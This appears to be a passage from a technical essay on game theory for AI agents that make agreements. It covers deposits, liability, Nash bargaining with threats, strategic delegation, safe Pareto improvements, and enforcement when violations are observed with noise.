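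Tying up a deposit of D costs (1 − δ) × D per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deposit of 1.2 is enough and costs the agent 0.12 a round. With a discount factor of 0.2, the deposit must exceed 5 and costs more than 4 a round, which is more than twice what the agreement is worth to the agent. The deposit is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 1/3, the same threshold as for the threat of permanent joint violation. But this cost depends on the principal's patience. If the discount factor is low because the operator may shut the agent down tomorrow, the principal still gets the refund.

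Someone must also hold the deposit. Fligler points out that even when fines are burned, an outside party must be able to collect what the violator gives up, or at least make sure it is destroyed and not kept by another player. An enforcer that kept the fines for itself would have a reason to find violations.

Access to a platform can serve as the stake if the agent's business depends on it, and the platform then does not have to hold any money. If a banned agent can earn only the 1 a round it would get without an agreement, it loses as much from a permanent ban as it would from permanent joint violation. But an operator that can cheaply register a new agent escapes most of this loss, so the platform has to ban the principal and recognise its later agents.

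The third possibility is to make the principal liable. Fligler suggests treating the penalty as a debt for signers that cannot pay at once, if all parties agree in advance. When an agent signs, its principal would have to owe the debt, because a debt owed by the agent alone would disappear when the operator deleted the agent.

Liability deters the agent only to the extent that the agent takes its principal's losses into account. If the agent gains 1 from a violation and gives its principal's losses half the weight of that gain, a fine of 1.5 counts as 0.75 and does not deter it. The fine would have to exceed 2. With the smaller fine, the principal still loses 0.5 on each violation and so has a reason to restrict or replace the agent. That response comes only after the principal learns of a violation, and by then an agent that acts many times an hour may have committed many more.

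## How the power to punish changes the terms negotiated

Credible threats and penalty clauses can support many different agreements, so the agents still have to settle on one. The power to punish affects which one they choose, even if nobody uses it, because an agent that would suffer badly if the talks failed will accept worse terms to prevent that.

### The disagreement point

The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that two agents get if they reach no agreement. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for $20 and a distributor can sell it for $100. If neither can earn anything without the other, the disagreement point is zero for both, and an even split of the profit gives each $40. Suppose instead that the manufacturer could sell the item to someone else for $50. It would then earn $30 without the distributor, so only $50 of the $80 profit depends on their agreement. If they split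 that $50 evenly, the manufacturer gets $55 and the distributor $25, even though the other buyer never gets the item. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes a similar case, in which each extra dollar the outside buyer would pay moves 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer.

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), gave the standard rule for such splits. He assumed two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. If they get d_A and d_B without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair of payoffs (a, b), with neither below its disagreement payoff, that does the following:

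maximise (a − d_A) × (b − d_B)

The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions: no other feasible outcome is better for both agents than the one selected, agents in identical positions get the same payoff, changing the units in which an agent's payoff is measured doesn't change the outcome, and neither does removing an option the agents would not have chosen.

The rule becomes simpler if payoffs are transferable, meaning that the agents can pay each other and each unit paid costs the payer 1 and gives the recipient 1. Each agent then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. If T is the highest total the agents can reach together, A's share is

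A's share = (T + d_A − d_B) / 2

In the running game, joint compliance gives a T of 6. Without the punishment stage, both agents would violate if they had no agreement, so d_A and d_B are both 1 and each agent gets 3 under the agreement.

### Committing to a threat

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to agents that can choose what happens if the talks fail. Both agents first commit to threats, then demand payoffs. If the two demands can be met together, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

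The second stage has many equilibria, since demands of 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do demands of 3 and 3. Nash needed a further argument to single out his own solution. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives a stronger justification for that choice by working out a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue.

With transferable payoffs, A's share depends only on the difference d_A − d_B. A therefore picks the threat that maximizes this difference, and B picks the one that minimizes it. Suppose only A can punish, with the usual losses of 0.5 to itself and 3 to B. The table shows A's payoff minus B's for each pair of threats.

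| | B threatens to comply | B threatens to violate |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens to comply | 0 | −4 |
| A threatens to violate | 4 | 0 |
| A threatens to comply and punish | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| A threatens to violate and punish | 6.5 | 2.5 |

A's best threat is to violate and punish, and B's is to violate. If the talks failed, A would get 0.5 and B would get −2. A's share of the agreement is therefore (6 + 2.5) / 2 = 4.25, and B's is 1.75. Both agents comply, B pays A 1.25, and A never punishes.

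In general, if punishing lowers A's payoff by c and B's by h, the power to punish moves (h − c) / 2 from B to A. A gains only if the punishment would hurt B more than it would hurt A.

A's advantage also depends on B being able to pay. Suppose the agents can't make payments and can only use a shared lottery to decide who complies. To raise A's payoff above 3, the lottery must sometimes let A violate alone, which takes 3 from B for every 1 it gives A. The Nash product is highest at joint compliance, so both agents get 3 despite A's threat. The punishment would change the terms only if it took more than 5.5 from B.

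A must also be able to commit to its threat. Otherwise the threat is not credible in a single round, so the disagreement point returns to 1 each and the split to 3 each. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) model the bargaining as alternating offers, with and without commitment to threats. They get the standard theory's results only by adding assumptions, which they conclude the standard analysis makes implicitly. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts, where agents can react to each other over time.

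### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai turn this reasoning into a formula for any two-player game with transferable payoffs. They split the game into a cooperative part, in which both players get the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, in which each tries to get ahead of the other. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the solutions of the two parts:

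A's value = ½ × max [u_A + u_B] + min-max value of ½ × [u_A − u_B]

One of their examples has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Together they earn the most if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, for a total of $240. If each only wanted to outdo the other, both would go to the beach, where the first would earn $50 and the second $100. The value splits the $240 equally, then moves $25, half of the second seller's $50 lead, from the first to the second. This leaves them with $95 and $145. Since the first earns only $40 at the airport, the second pays it the other $55.

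According to *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a computer can find the value quickly because both parts are easy to solve. With transferable payoffs and full information, the value agrees with the solutions of Nash and several later theorists. In the running game, when only A can punish, it again gives 4.25 and 1.75.

An arbitrator might instead compare what each agent can guarantee itself. A's guarantee is 1 because B cannot punish, and B's is −2, so this method would give A 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. Kalai and Kalai object that this ignores the harm an agent would suffer by carrying out its threat. In one of their games, both players get 2 if the first cooperates, but the first can instead reduce the second's payoff to 0. If the first would still get 2 after doing so, the coco value gives it 3 and the second player 1. If it would suffer a large loss, the coco value gives each player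 2, while the method based on guarantees still gives 3 and 1.

Kalai and Kalai propose the coco value as a fair and efficient settlement, not as a description of how people bargain, and they define it only for two players. Someone must be able to enforce the settlement, and the players need a reason to accept it when one of them could do better by committing first.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this problem with a lawn that two neighbours share. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets $1 and the other gets $5. Otherwise, both get nothing. The coco value is $3 each, so the neighbour who doesn't water pays the other $2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, that neighbour could refuse to pay and expect the other to water anyway. Each would then have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. But the neighbour with the working sprinkler could irrevocably instruct a gardener to water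 only if the other pays $4. Kalai and Kalai want a settlement that balances such contradictory commitments, so under the coco value no player gains by giving up an option.

### If both agents can punish

If both agents in the running game can punish, each threatens to violate and punish, so a failed negotiation gives each −2.5. Neither has an advantage, so the split returns to 3 each. But failure now leaves each agent 5.5 worse off than an agreement would, up from 2 when neither could punish.

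This matters because real negotiations sometimes fail. Suppose each principal chooses between an ordinary agent and a tough one. If the talks fail, an ordinary agent violates but doesn't punish, while a tough agent does both. Each side knows which kind the other has sent, and one negotiation in ten fails for unrelated reasons. The table shows the average payoffs, with A's principal first.

| | B's agent is ordinary | B's agent is tough |
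|---|---|---|
| A's agent is ordinary | 2.8, 2.8 | 1.375, 3.875 |
| A's agent is tough | 3.875, 1.375 | 2.45, 2.45 |

The option to punish has created a second prisoner's dilemma, in the choice of agents. Each principal does better by sending a tough agent, whatever the other sends, so both get 2.45 when they could have had 2.8 with ordinary agents.

### Sending a tougher agent

Economists call this use of agents strategic delegation. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a simple example. One player divides $6 by offering the other either $1 or $5, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player that cares only about money accepts $1, so the first player offers $1. But the second player can hire a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the first player can see this contract, it offers $5. Hiring the delegate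 is worthwhile if the fee and other hiring costs total less than $4.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990) proves a much more general result. If the principals all know each other's contracts with their agents, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Joint compliance in the running game is one such outcome. The theorem does not single out a fair outcome, so the principals still have to bargain, now through their choice of contracts.

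The commitment is weaker if the other side can't see the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that an ordinary contract could fully align the agent with its principal. He adds that this condition usually fails, and that a contract written for other reasons, such as sharing risk, may then incidentally commit the agent.

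In the $6 example, a player that faces a delegate with a hidden contract can offer $5 and keep $1 for certain, or offer $1 and keep $5 if the delegate is soft. It offers $5 only if it thinks the delegate is tough with a probability of at least 4/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the player should believe this, because nobody would pay for a delegate who would accept $1 anyway. This inference is weaker for AI agents. Many principals use them to save time, so the player can infer little about an agent's instructions from its presence.

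Even a visible contract fails if the principal can secretly change it. After an offer of $1, the principal can promise the delegate slightly more than its fee to accept the offer, and both of them gain. A player that expects this offers $1. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* (Gerratana and Koçkesen) finds that a renegotiable contract can still commit a player if something obstructs renegotiation. In its model, the obstacle is that the player knows something the third party to the contract does not.

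Changes do less harm when the other side sees them in time. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts before the final versions become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can even use them to reach the highest joint profit. An operator that can edit its agent's instructions during a negotiation is in a weaker position. A counterpart will take the agent's toughness seriously only if it can check that the instructions are still in force.

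### Incompatible commitments

If both sides commit to tough demands, they may fail to agree even though both would gain from a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing the total payoff of 6 from joint compliance, and each can try to commit to taking 4.5. An attempt succeeds half the time. If only one succeeds, the other agent accepts 1.5. If neither succeeds, each gets 3. If both succeed, the talks fail and each gets 1.

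If the other agent tries to commit, an agent averages 2.5 by trying too and 2.25 by staying flexible. If the other agent stays flexible, it averages 3.75 by trying and 3 by staying flexible. Both agents therefore try, and a quarter of their negotiations fail. Each averages 2.5, less than the 3 they would have had if both had stayed flexible. If attempts succeeded more than three quarters of the time, an agent that expected the other to try would do better to stay flexible.

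The power to punish should make failure rarer. If failure leads to mutual punishment, at −2.5 each, an agent that tries to commit when the other also tries gets only 1.625, so it does better to stay flexible. But the power to punish also increases what an agent gains by convincing the other that it will not back down, because the other has more to fear.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study larger groups. In each round, every member can declare that it will reject any offer below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a given probability. A randomly chosen member then makes a proposal. When proposals need unanimous consent, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists. Equilibria without such delay exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

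Requiring the consent of all but one member is enough to remove the delay. The proposer can then leave out a stubborn member, so members compete to be included. This result applies to strategies that do not depend on earlier rounds. A disadvantage of majority voting is that the majority can impose a punishment rule on members that voted against it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, which keeps the agents' bargaining positions but changes what happens when those positions are incompatible. It is a change in the agents' strategies that makes no party worse off, however they would otherwise have played, and sometimes makes at least one better off. For example, two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals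 its chance of winning the war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first principal and 3 to the second, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may expect the other's assistant to give way, so both may send assistants that insist on their principal's favourite slot.

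To avoid this, each principal can wrap its original program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, it carries out the improvement.
4. In all other cases, it does what its original program would have done.

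Here, both programs could replace a missed meeting with the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well by adding renegotiation to whichever program it already prefers. The proof's main assumption is that the players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

But the programs must still agree on which improvement to make, and each player may prefer a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each player then gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each player. The method cannot guarantee more, because the players may still fail to agree on anything better.

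In the running game without payments, the lowest efficient payoff is 0, which an agent gets when it complies and the other violates. So the guarantee would protect two tough agents from getting −2.5 each, but if both agents violate, it would not lead them to comply.

The assumption that nobody reacts to a willingness to renegotiate may also be wrong. In the example with demands of 4.5, agents had a reason to stay flexible when failure gave them −2.5 each, but not when it gave them 1 each. If renegotiation makes failure less bad, the other side may make tougher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that programs can read each other's code exactly and recognise a renegotiation program by its form, which would be difficult with language-model agents.

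### Conditional disclosure

Negotiations can also fail because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose A claims it can punish B, but B suspects a bluff. B has no reason to give A more than 3 if A is bluffing, but A may reject anything below 4.25 if it is telling the truth. A could prove its claim by showing B how the punishment works, but B might then learn how to block it.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives a similar example about war. One country offers to divide a territory without knowing whether the other's army is weak or strong. The second country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country would gain by attacking the right site but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack either site without an inspection. A strong country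 therefore refuses the inspection. If the first country thinks the other is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

In other settings, everyone who can prove their strength does so, because others would take silence as a sign of weakness. That fails here because the proof also exposes the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side disclose its information only if the other has committed to a suitable response. The second country would admit inspectors only if the first had committed to making a fair offer and not attacking the weak point.

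They prove a folk theorem for agents with this ability. The agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment, given what it knows about itself. This includes every efficient outcome. If one agent departs from the plan, the others punish it without disclosing their information to it. Several punishers may need to share that information with one another to punish effectively.

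The result requires proofs that agents cannot fake and commitments that can depend on each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that systems of the time lacked these abilities, and they present their model as an upper limit on cooperation. Disclosure also does not make the terms fair. If A proves that it can punish B, the agents avoid a breakdown, but B still gets only 1.75.

### Limiting the punishments in a rule

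The parties can reduce this advantage by limiting the punishments that a rule allows, for example by capping the harm at 1.2, which is still enough to deter violations. If only A can punish, and it loses 0.5 by doing so, this cap reduces its bargaining advantage from 1.25 to 0.35.

The rule could also require the punisher to give up more. If A had to give up 1.2 to take 1.2 from B, threatening B would gain A nothing in the bargaining, but A would also be less willing to punish real violations. Under the plan in which a victim that doesn't punish loses the agreement, the victim would need a discount factor of at least 3/8 to punish, compared with 1/5 when it gives up 0.5.

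A third option is to let an agent punish only if it has complied. A could then no longer threaten to both violate and punish. It could threaten to comply and punish B's violation, but this would leave A with −0.5 and B with 1. A would do better to threaten only to violate, so the split would return to 3 each. The victim of a real violation could still punish. This limit also rules out the exploitation described earlier, in which B violates in every round and punishes A for doing the same.

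All these limits require something that can stop an agent from punishing when the rule forbids it. The parties can easily limit a penalty that only their escrow service can impose, but they may have little control over an agent that can flood another agent's server or file false complaints without anyone's permission.

### When to refuse a rule

If an agent would gain a power only by signing a rule, that power cannot influence the negotiation over the rule, because the agent wouldn't have it if the talks failed. After signing, the agent can use the power to demand new terms. A principal should therefore consider both the terms on offer and what the rule would let the other parties demand later.

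Suppose B's principal would get 1 a round without a rule and 3 under a rule that lets only A punish. If A later reopens the terms, B gets 1.75 if the new talks succeed and −2 if they fail. On average, B then does worse than with no rule if the talks fail more than one time in five. If both agents can punish, B gets 3 if the talks succeed and −2.5 if they fail, so it does worse than with no rule only if they fail more than 4 times in 11. These figures assume equal bargaining skill. If A bargains better than B, it might push B's share down towards −2, the most B can guarantee itself when only A can punish.

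B's principal also has to ask whether the agreement needs the power to punish. If both agents have a discount factor of at least 1/3 and cannot escape a bad record by changing names, the threat to stop complying is enough to sustain the agreement. B's principal should then refuse the punishment clause and offer to sign the rest. If the agents are less patient, a limited punishment may be worth accepting, because without it they may both violate the agreement.

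A right to leave makes a harsh rule safer if leaving also ends the others' power to punish. B can then return to 1 a round, so A can threaten it only until its exit takes effect. This right is especially important in a group that can add punishments by majority vote, because a member could otherwise face punishments that its principal never agreed to.

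## Enforcement when violations are observed with error

The clauses discussed so far rely on an enforcer that always knows who violated the rule, but real evidence contains mistakes. In the database example, the log may count a query twice after a dropped connection, and a firm may hide some of its queries by sending them through another account. Such a log is a public signal, which is evidence about conduct that all agents see alike and that may be wrong. A false positive occurs when the signal leads the enforcer to flag a compliant agent as a violator.

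### The price of false positives

Suppose the enforcer checks each agent separately in every round of the running game. It flags a violator with probability p and a compliant agent with a lower probability q, and each flagged agent pays a burned fine of F. Violating the rule still raises an agent's payoff by 1, but it also raises the expected fine from qF to pF. The fine deters violations if

(p − q) × F ≥ 1

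so the smallest deterrent fine is 1/(p − q). If both agents comply, each still pays this fine with probability q, which leaves it with an average of

3 − q/(p − q)

The table compares reliable evidence with two kinds of noisy evidence.

| | p = 1, q = 0 | p = 0.8, q = 0.1 | p = 0.5, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest deterrent fine | 1 | 1.43 | 5 |
| Payoff if both comply | 3 | 2.86 | 1.5 |
| Each agent's guarantee | 0 | −0.14 | −1.5 |

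If the fine deters all violations, every fine the enforcer collects comes from a compliant agent mistakenly recorded as violating the rule. The enforcer cannot waive these fines, because the fine would then deter no one.

The loss q/(p − q) equals 1/(p/q − 1), so it depends only on the ratio of p to q. Without a rule, both agents violate and get 1 each. Signing is better only if the loss is less than 2, which requires p/q to exceed 1.5. If an enforcer catches 90% of violators but also flags 60% of compliant agents, the ratio is exactly 1.5 and the agents gain nothing from the rule.

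Signing also lowers the payoff that an agent can guarantee itself. If B violates regardless, A gets 0 − qF by complying and 1 − pF by violating too. With the smallest deterrent fine, both payoffs equal −q/(p − q), so A's guarantee falls from 1 to −0.14 with the better evidence and to −1.5 with the worse evidence. Compared with having no rule, signing with the worse evidence gains A 0.5 a round if B complies but loses A 2.5 a round if B malfunctions and keeps violating. A would do better without the rule if it expected B to violate in more than one round in six despite the fine.

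The enforcer can often choose how much evidence it needs before it flags an agent. Suppose it flags only agents that clearly exceed the limit, which lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5 and q from 0.1 to 0.05. It now misses half of all violations, so the fine has to rise from 1.43 to 2.22. But the agents' payoff rises slightly, from 2.86 to 2.89, because the ratio of p to q has risen from 8 to 10. Fewer, larger fines based on stronger evidence therefore waste less, as long as the agents can pay them.

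### Punishment periods after false alarms

Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to a public signal without an enforcer. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members choose their output secretly and see only the market price. The price may fall because a member has produced too much or because demand was weak. The members hold back production until the price drops below an agreed trigger, then compete as usual for a fixed number of periods before returning to the cartel's terms (Levin, 2006, *Repeated Games II*, lecture notes).

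A similar plan works in the running game. Suppose the only evidence is an alarm, such as slow service at the database, that sounds with probability 0.1 if both agents comply and 0.8 if exactly one violates. After an alarm, both agents violate for a fixed number of rounds, ignoring any new alarms, and then comply again. At a discount factor of 0.9, one such round is enough to deter violations, and each agent averages 2.83. If the agents stopped complying for good after the first alarm, each would average only 2.05, because a false alarm would eventually end the agreement.

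With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, no length of punishment deters violations at this discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment has to last 15 rounds, so the agents spend more than four fifths of their time punishing each other and average 1.49.

No agent violates the rules in these equilibria. When the evidence indicates a violation, each agent knows that it complied and expects that the other did too, but both must still carry out the punishment. If they dismissed the evidence as false, an agent could violate the rules without consequences. The agents are even more tempted to forgive than they would be with reliable evidence, because both believe that no violation occurred.

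A cartel that sets a lower trigger price has fewer price wars but makes cheating more attractive. Longer price wars deter cheating but sacrifice more profit. According to Levin, Green and Porter's main result is that firms can't achieve full monopoly profits, because price wars occur in equilibrium.

People may not choose the most efficient length of punishment. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study published by the US Federal Trade Commission, tested Green and Porter's theory and found some support for it, but also found that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones.

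### Finding equilibria from their payoffs

There are too many possible punishment plans to check one by one. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) developed a method that works with payoffs instead. It treats an agent's future payoff as a reward that depends on the current signal, like a bonus an employer might pay after a good result. The agents have no employer to pay them, so each promised payoff must itself come from an equilibrium.

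An agent's average payoff v has two parts:

v = (1 − δ) × payoff now + δ × expected future payoff

A set of possible payoffs, W, is called self-generating if the agents can produce every payoff in it by choosing actions now and promising payoffs from W after each signal, with no agent able to gain by choosing a different action. Every payoff in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff, because the promised payoffs are also in W and can be produced in the same way.

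Levin illustrates the method with a noisy prisoner's dilemma in which the players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. In the running game, suppose that the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 if both agents comply, 0.6 if one violates and 0.9 if both do. The agents comply after a quiet round and violate after an alarm. At a discount factor of 0.6, an agent averages 2.77 when the agents are about to comply and 1.23 when they are about to violate. These two payoffs form a self-generating set:

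- An agent that should comply gets 2.71 if it violates once and then follows the plan, which is less than 2.77.
- An agent that should violate gets 1.11 if it complies once, which is less than 1.23.

This plan works only if the agents' discount factor lies between 0.56 and 0.71. Less patient agents would violate when they should comply, and more patient ones would comply during the punishment. Complying then makes a quiet round more likely, which helps end the punishment early.

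The method can also compute all the equilibrium payoffs. It starts with a set large enough to contain them all and keeps only the payoffs that agents can produce with promises of future payoffs from that set. Repeating this step shrinks the set towards the set of equilibrium payoffs.

Under certain conditions, an efficient equilibrium has the bang-bang property, meaning that it promises only extreme payoffs, such as the best and the worst available. For example, with alarm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents could hold a public lottery after each alarm. With probability 8.5% they stop complying forever, and otherwise they carry on as if nothing had happened. This raises their average payoff to 2.86, slightly more than the 2.83 they get from punishing every alarm for one round.

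The blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes a passage about cartels from a 1992 survey by Pearce. After each period, the cartel's members either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one, so they only ever produce two quantities. Pearce explains that milder punishment after a wider range of prices is usually more wasteful, because the wider range makes it harder to distinguish cheating from weak demand.

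### A loss that patience does not remove

The best average the agents can reach is 3 − q/(p − q), or 2.86, with either the lottery or a burned fine. Patience removes nearly all of the loss from punishment when evidence is perfect, but has no effect on the loss when the alarm is noisy.

An agent that violates gains 1 now and raises the probability of an alarm from q to p. To deter violations, an alarm must therefore reduce the present value of the agent's future payoffs by at least 1/(p − q). Alarms still occur with probability q when both agents comply, so each round brings an expected loss of at least q/(p − q). A shorter or less likely punishment is enough to deter a more patient agent, but the loss it must impose is the same.

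This is a case of a bound associated with Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. For agents that all suffer together after a bad signal, it has the form

best payoff = payoff from cooperation − (gain from violating) / (p/q − 1)

The agents must still be patient enough to reach the bound. If joint violation is the worst that can follow an alarm, they need a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + 2p − 3q). This is 1/3 with perfect evidence, 0.43 when p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, and 0.91 when p = 0.5 and q = 0.3.

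Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) had already found a loss of this kind in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*. Two partners choose how much effort to put into a project and see only whether it succeeds. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a constant times the square of its effort. With a constant of 2.8, each partner gets about 0.27 in the equilibrium of a single round, while the jointly best effort would give each about 0.36. In the repeated game, no equilibrium gives them an average of more than 0.30 at any discount factor below 1.

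The partners can reach 0.30 by working harder than is jointly best. If each puts in an effort of 0.5, the project is certain to succeed, so a failure proves that someone has shirked. They then never punish each other by mistake, but they work too hard in every round. Agents that share a database could do something similar by agreeing on a limit so low that the service never slows down if both comply.

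Reporting the evidence less often can also lower the loss. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom distinguish between making agents more patient, letting them act more often and giving them information sooner. These changes have the same effect when agents observe each other perfectly, but not when the evidence is noisy.

If the alarm sounds with probability 0.5 after a violation and 0.3 when both agents comply, agents who hear it every round are left with 1.5 per round. They do better if the database reveals its alarms only every third round and they are punished only if the alarm sounded in all three. If both comply, this happens with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. A single violation raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. Ignoring discounting within the three rounds, the punishment must take 1/0.018, or about 56, from each agent to offset the gain of 1 from a violation. Compliant agents then lose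 0.027 × 56 = 1.5 every three rounds, or 0.5 per round, so their average rises to 2.5. Each further violation in the three rounds raises the probability of punishment by more than the last, so violating more than once isn't worthwhile either.

Delayed reporting works only if the agents cannot observe the alarms before the report. Otherwise, after one round without an alarm, they would know that no punishment was coming and would violate for the rest of the period. The punishment is also large, about 37 times what the agreement is worth to them per round.

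Chan and Zhang (2021) generalise this result in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*. They study contracts that last for many periods and that players must finance themselves. The efficiency loss over the whole contract cannot be lower than the part of the one-period loss that becomes self-evident at the end of each period, meaning that all players know of it whenever it occurs. Over many periods, the players can come close to this minimum with a contract that includes payments to one another. Linking the periods does not reduce the loss if all players immediately observe every signal of a violation.

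### Moving payoff between agents

The loss arises because a punishment takes payoff from one agent without giving it to the other. The enforcer can avoid this by flagging A and B separately and making a flagged agent pay 1/(p − q) to the other. The payment deters violations just as a fine that goes to neither agent does, because what an agent receives depends only on the other agent's flags. If both comply, each pays and receives q/(p − q) on average, so both average 3.

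Compensation also restores the payoff each agent can guarantee itself to 1. If B violates the rule in every round, A gets 0 from complying, pays an average of qF in fines and receives an average of pF in compensation. A's average net payoff is (p − q)F, which equals 1 at the smallest fine that deters violations, so A is no worse off than without the rule.

The payments can still be large enough to require a deposit. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a flagged agent must pay 5. If an enforcer returns deposits one round later and the discount factor is 0.9, the deposit must be about 5.6, and tying it up costs the agent about 0.56 a round. Burned fines would cost it much more, at 1.5 a round. Compensation also gives each agent a reason to get the other flagged, which becomes a problem when the agents supply the evidence.

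Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that patient agents can achieve nearly the same result without money. When a signal suggests that one agent broke the rules, the agents change their plans for later rounds in the other's favour. *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time* (Bernard and Frei, 2016) describes this as transferring future value among players.

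In the running game, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 might aim for 2.9 each. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, a flag against A must lower A's future average by about 0.014, from 2.9 to 2.886. The agents can raise B's to 2.914 at the same time, because both numbers are below 3. More patient agents need smaller shifts, so they can aim closer to 3. If bad luck pushes one agent's average too far down, the agents have to stop the drift, and the gap between 2.9 and 3 gives them room to do so.

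Without payments, the agents can't average exactly 3 each. Levin explains that they would have to comply in every round, whatever the signals, but an agent gains by violating if the signals never affect what happens later. Immediate payments avoid this problem because they add new outcomes to the game. For example, when only one agent is flagged, that agent may get 1.57 for the round and the other 4.43.

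Under Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's folk theorem, patient agents can come as close as they like to any outcome that they could sustain with perfect evidence, including the unfair ones. The theorem requires full dimensionality even for two agents, and the signals must meet two conditions:

1. Each of an agent's actions must affect the probabilities of the signals differently, and no mixture of its other actions may have the same effect.
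2. For every pair of agents, there must be some combination of actions at which the signals can tell a deviation by one from a deviation by the other.

When each agent has two actions, the second condition requires at least three possible signals. A separate flag for each agent provides four: neither agent is flagged, only A is, only B is, or both are. A single alarm that either sounds or does not provides only two.

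The theorem leaves open how patient the agents must be. In Bernard and Frei's model, where agents act continuously and watch a noisy signal whose drift depends on their actions, the outcomes they can sustain depend on how informative the signal is relative to the discount rate. Halving the noise lets agents with four times the discount rate sustain the same outcomes.

The agents may also not know the probabilities. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, look for strategies that remain an equilibrium whatever the true probabilities are. They prove a folk theorem for such strategies if the signals also let the agents work out which probabilities apply, even when one of them deviates. In a simple clause, the agents can set the fine for the worst case. If p is between 0.6 and 0.8 and q is between 0.1 and 0.2, a burned fine of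 1/(0.6 − 0.2) = 2.5 deters violations in every case. Compliant agents then average between 2.5 and 2.75. If they knew that p was 0.8 and q was 0.1, they could set a smaller fine and average 2.86.

### When the signal only says that somebody violated

Compensation fails if the evidence doesn't identify the violator. If the enforcer makes one agent pay the other whenever it detects a violation, whichever agent receives the payment has a reason to violate.

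Both agents are deterred only if each gets at least 1/(p − q) less after an alarm than after a quiet round, so their total must be at least 2/(p − q) lower. Payments between A and B leave the total unchanged, so the agents have to destroy the difference or give it to somebody else. If both comply, an alarm still occurs with probability q, so the expected loss is q/(p − q) per agent, the same as with burned fines.

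Radner and colleagues explain why the same problem does not arise when only one side is hard to observe, as with a worker and an employer. A good result can then raise the worker's payoff at the employer's expense, and a bad result can do the reverse. If both sides are hard to observe, both must do better after a good result than they do on average, so their average must fall short of the best outcome they could reach together.

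The parties can sometimes redesign the rule so that the evidence identifies the violator. Suppose A and B agree that only A may send large batches of queries in the morning and only B in the afternoon. A morning slowdown then suggests that B broke the rule, and an afternoon slowdown suggests that A did. Separate access keys would identify the violator more directly.

Collective punishment works better when the group's total result is known for certain and only the evidence about each member is noisy. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, 2023) studies an experimental game of this kind, in which members can commit to punishing everyone if cooperation falls short of a target. In theory, a group that meets its target is never punished, because its total is observed without error. But a single malfunctioning member can cause all the others to be punished.

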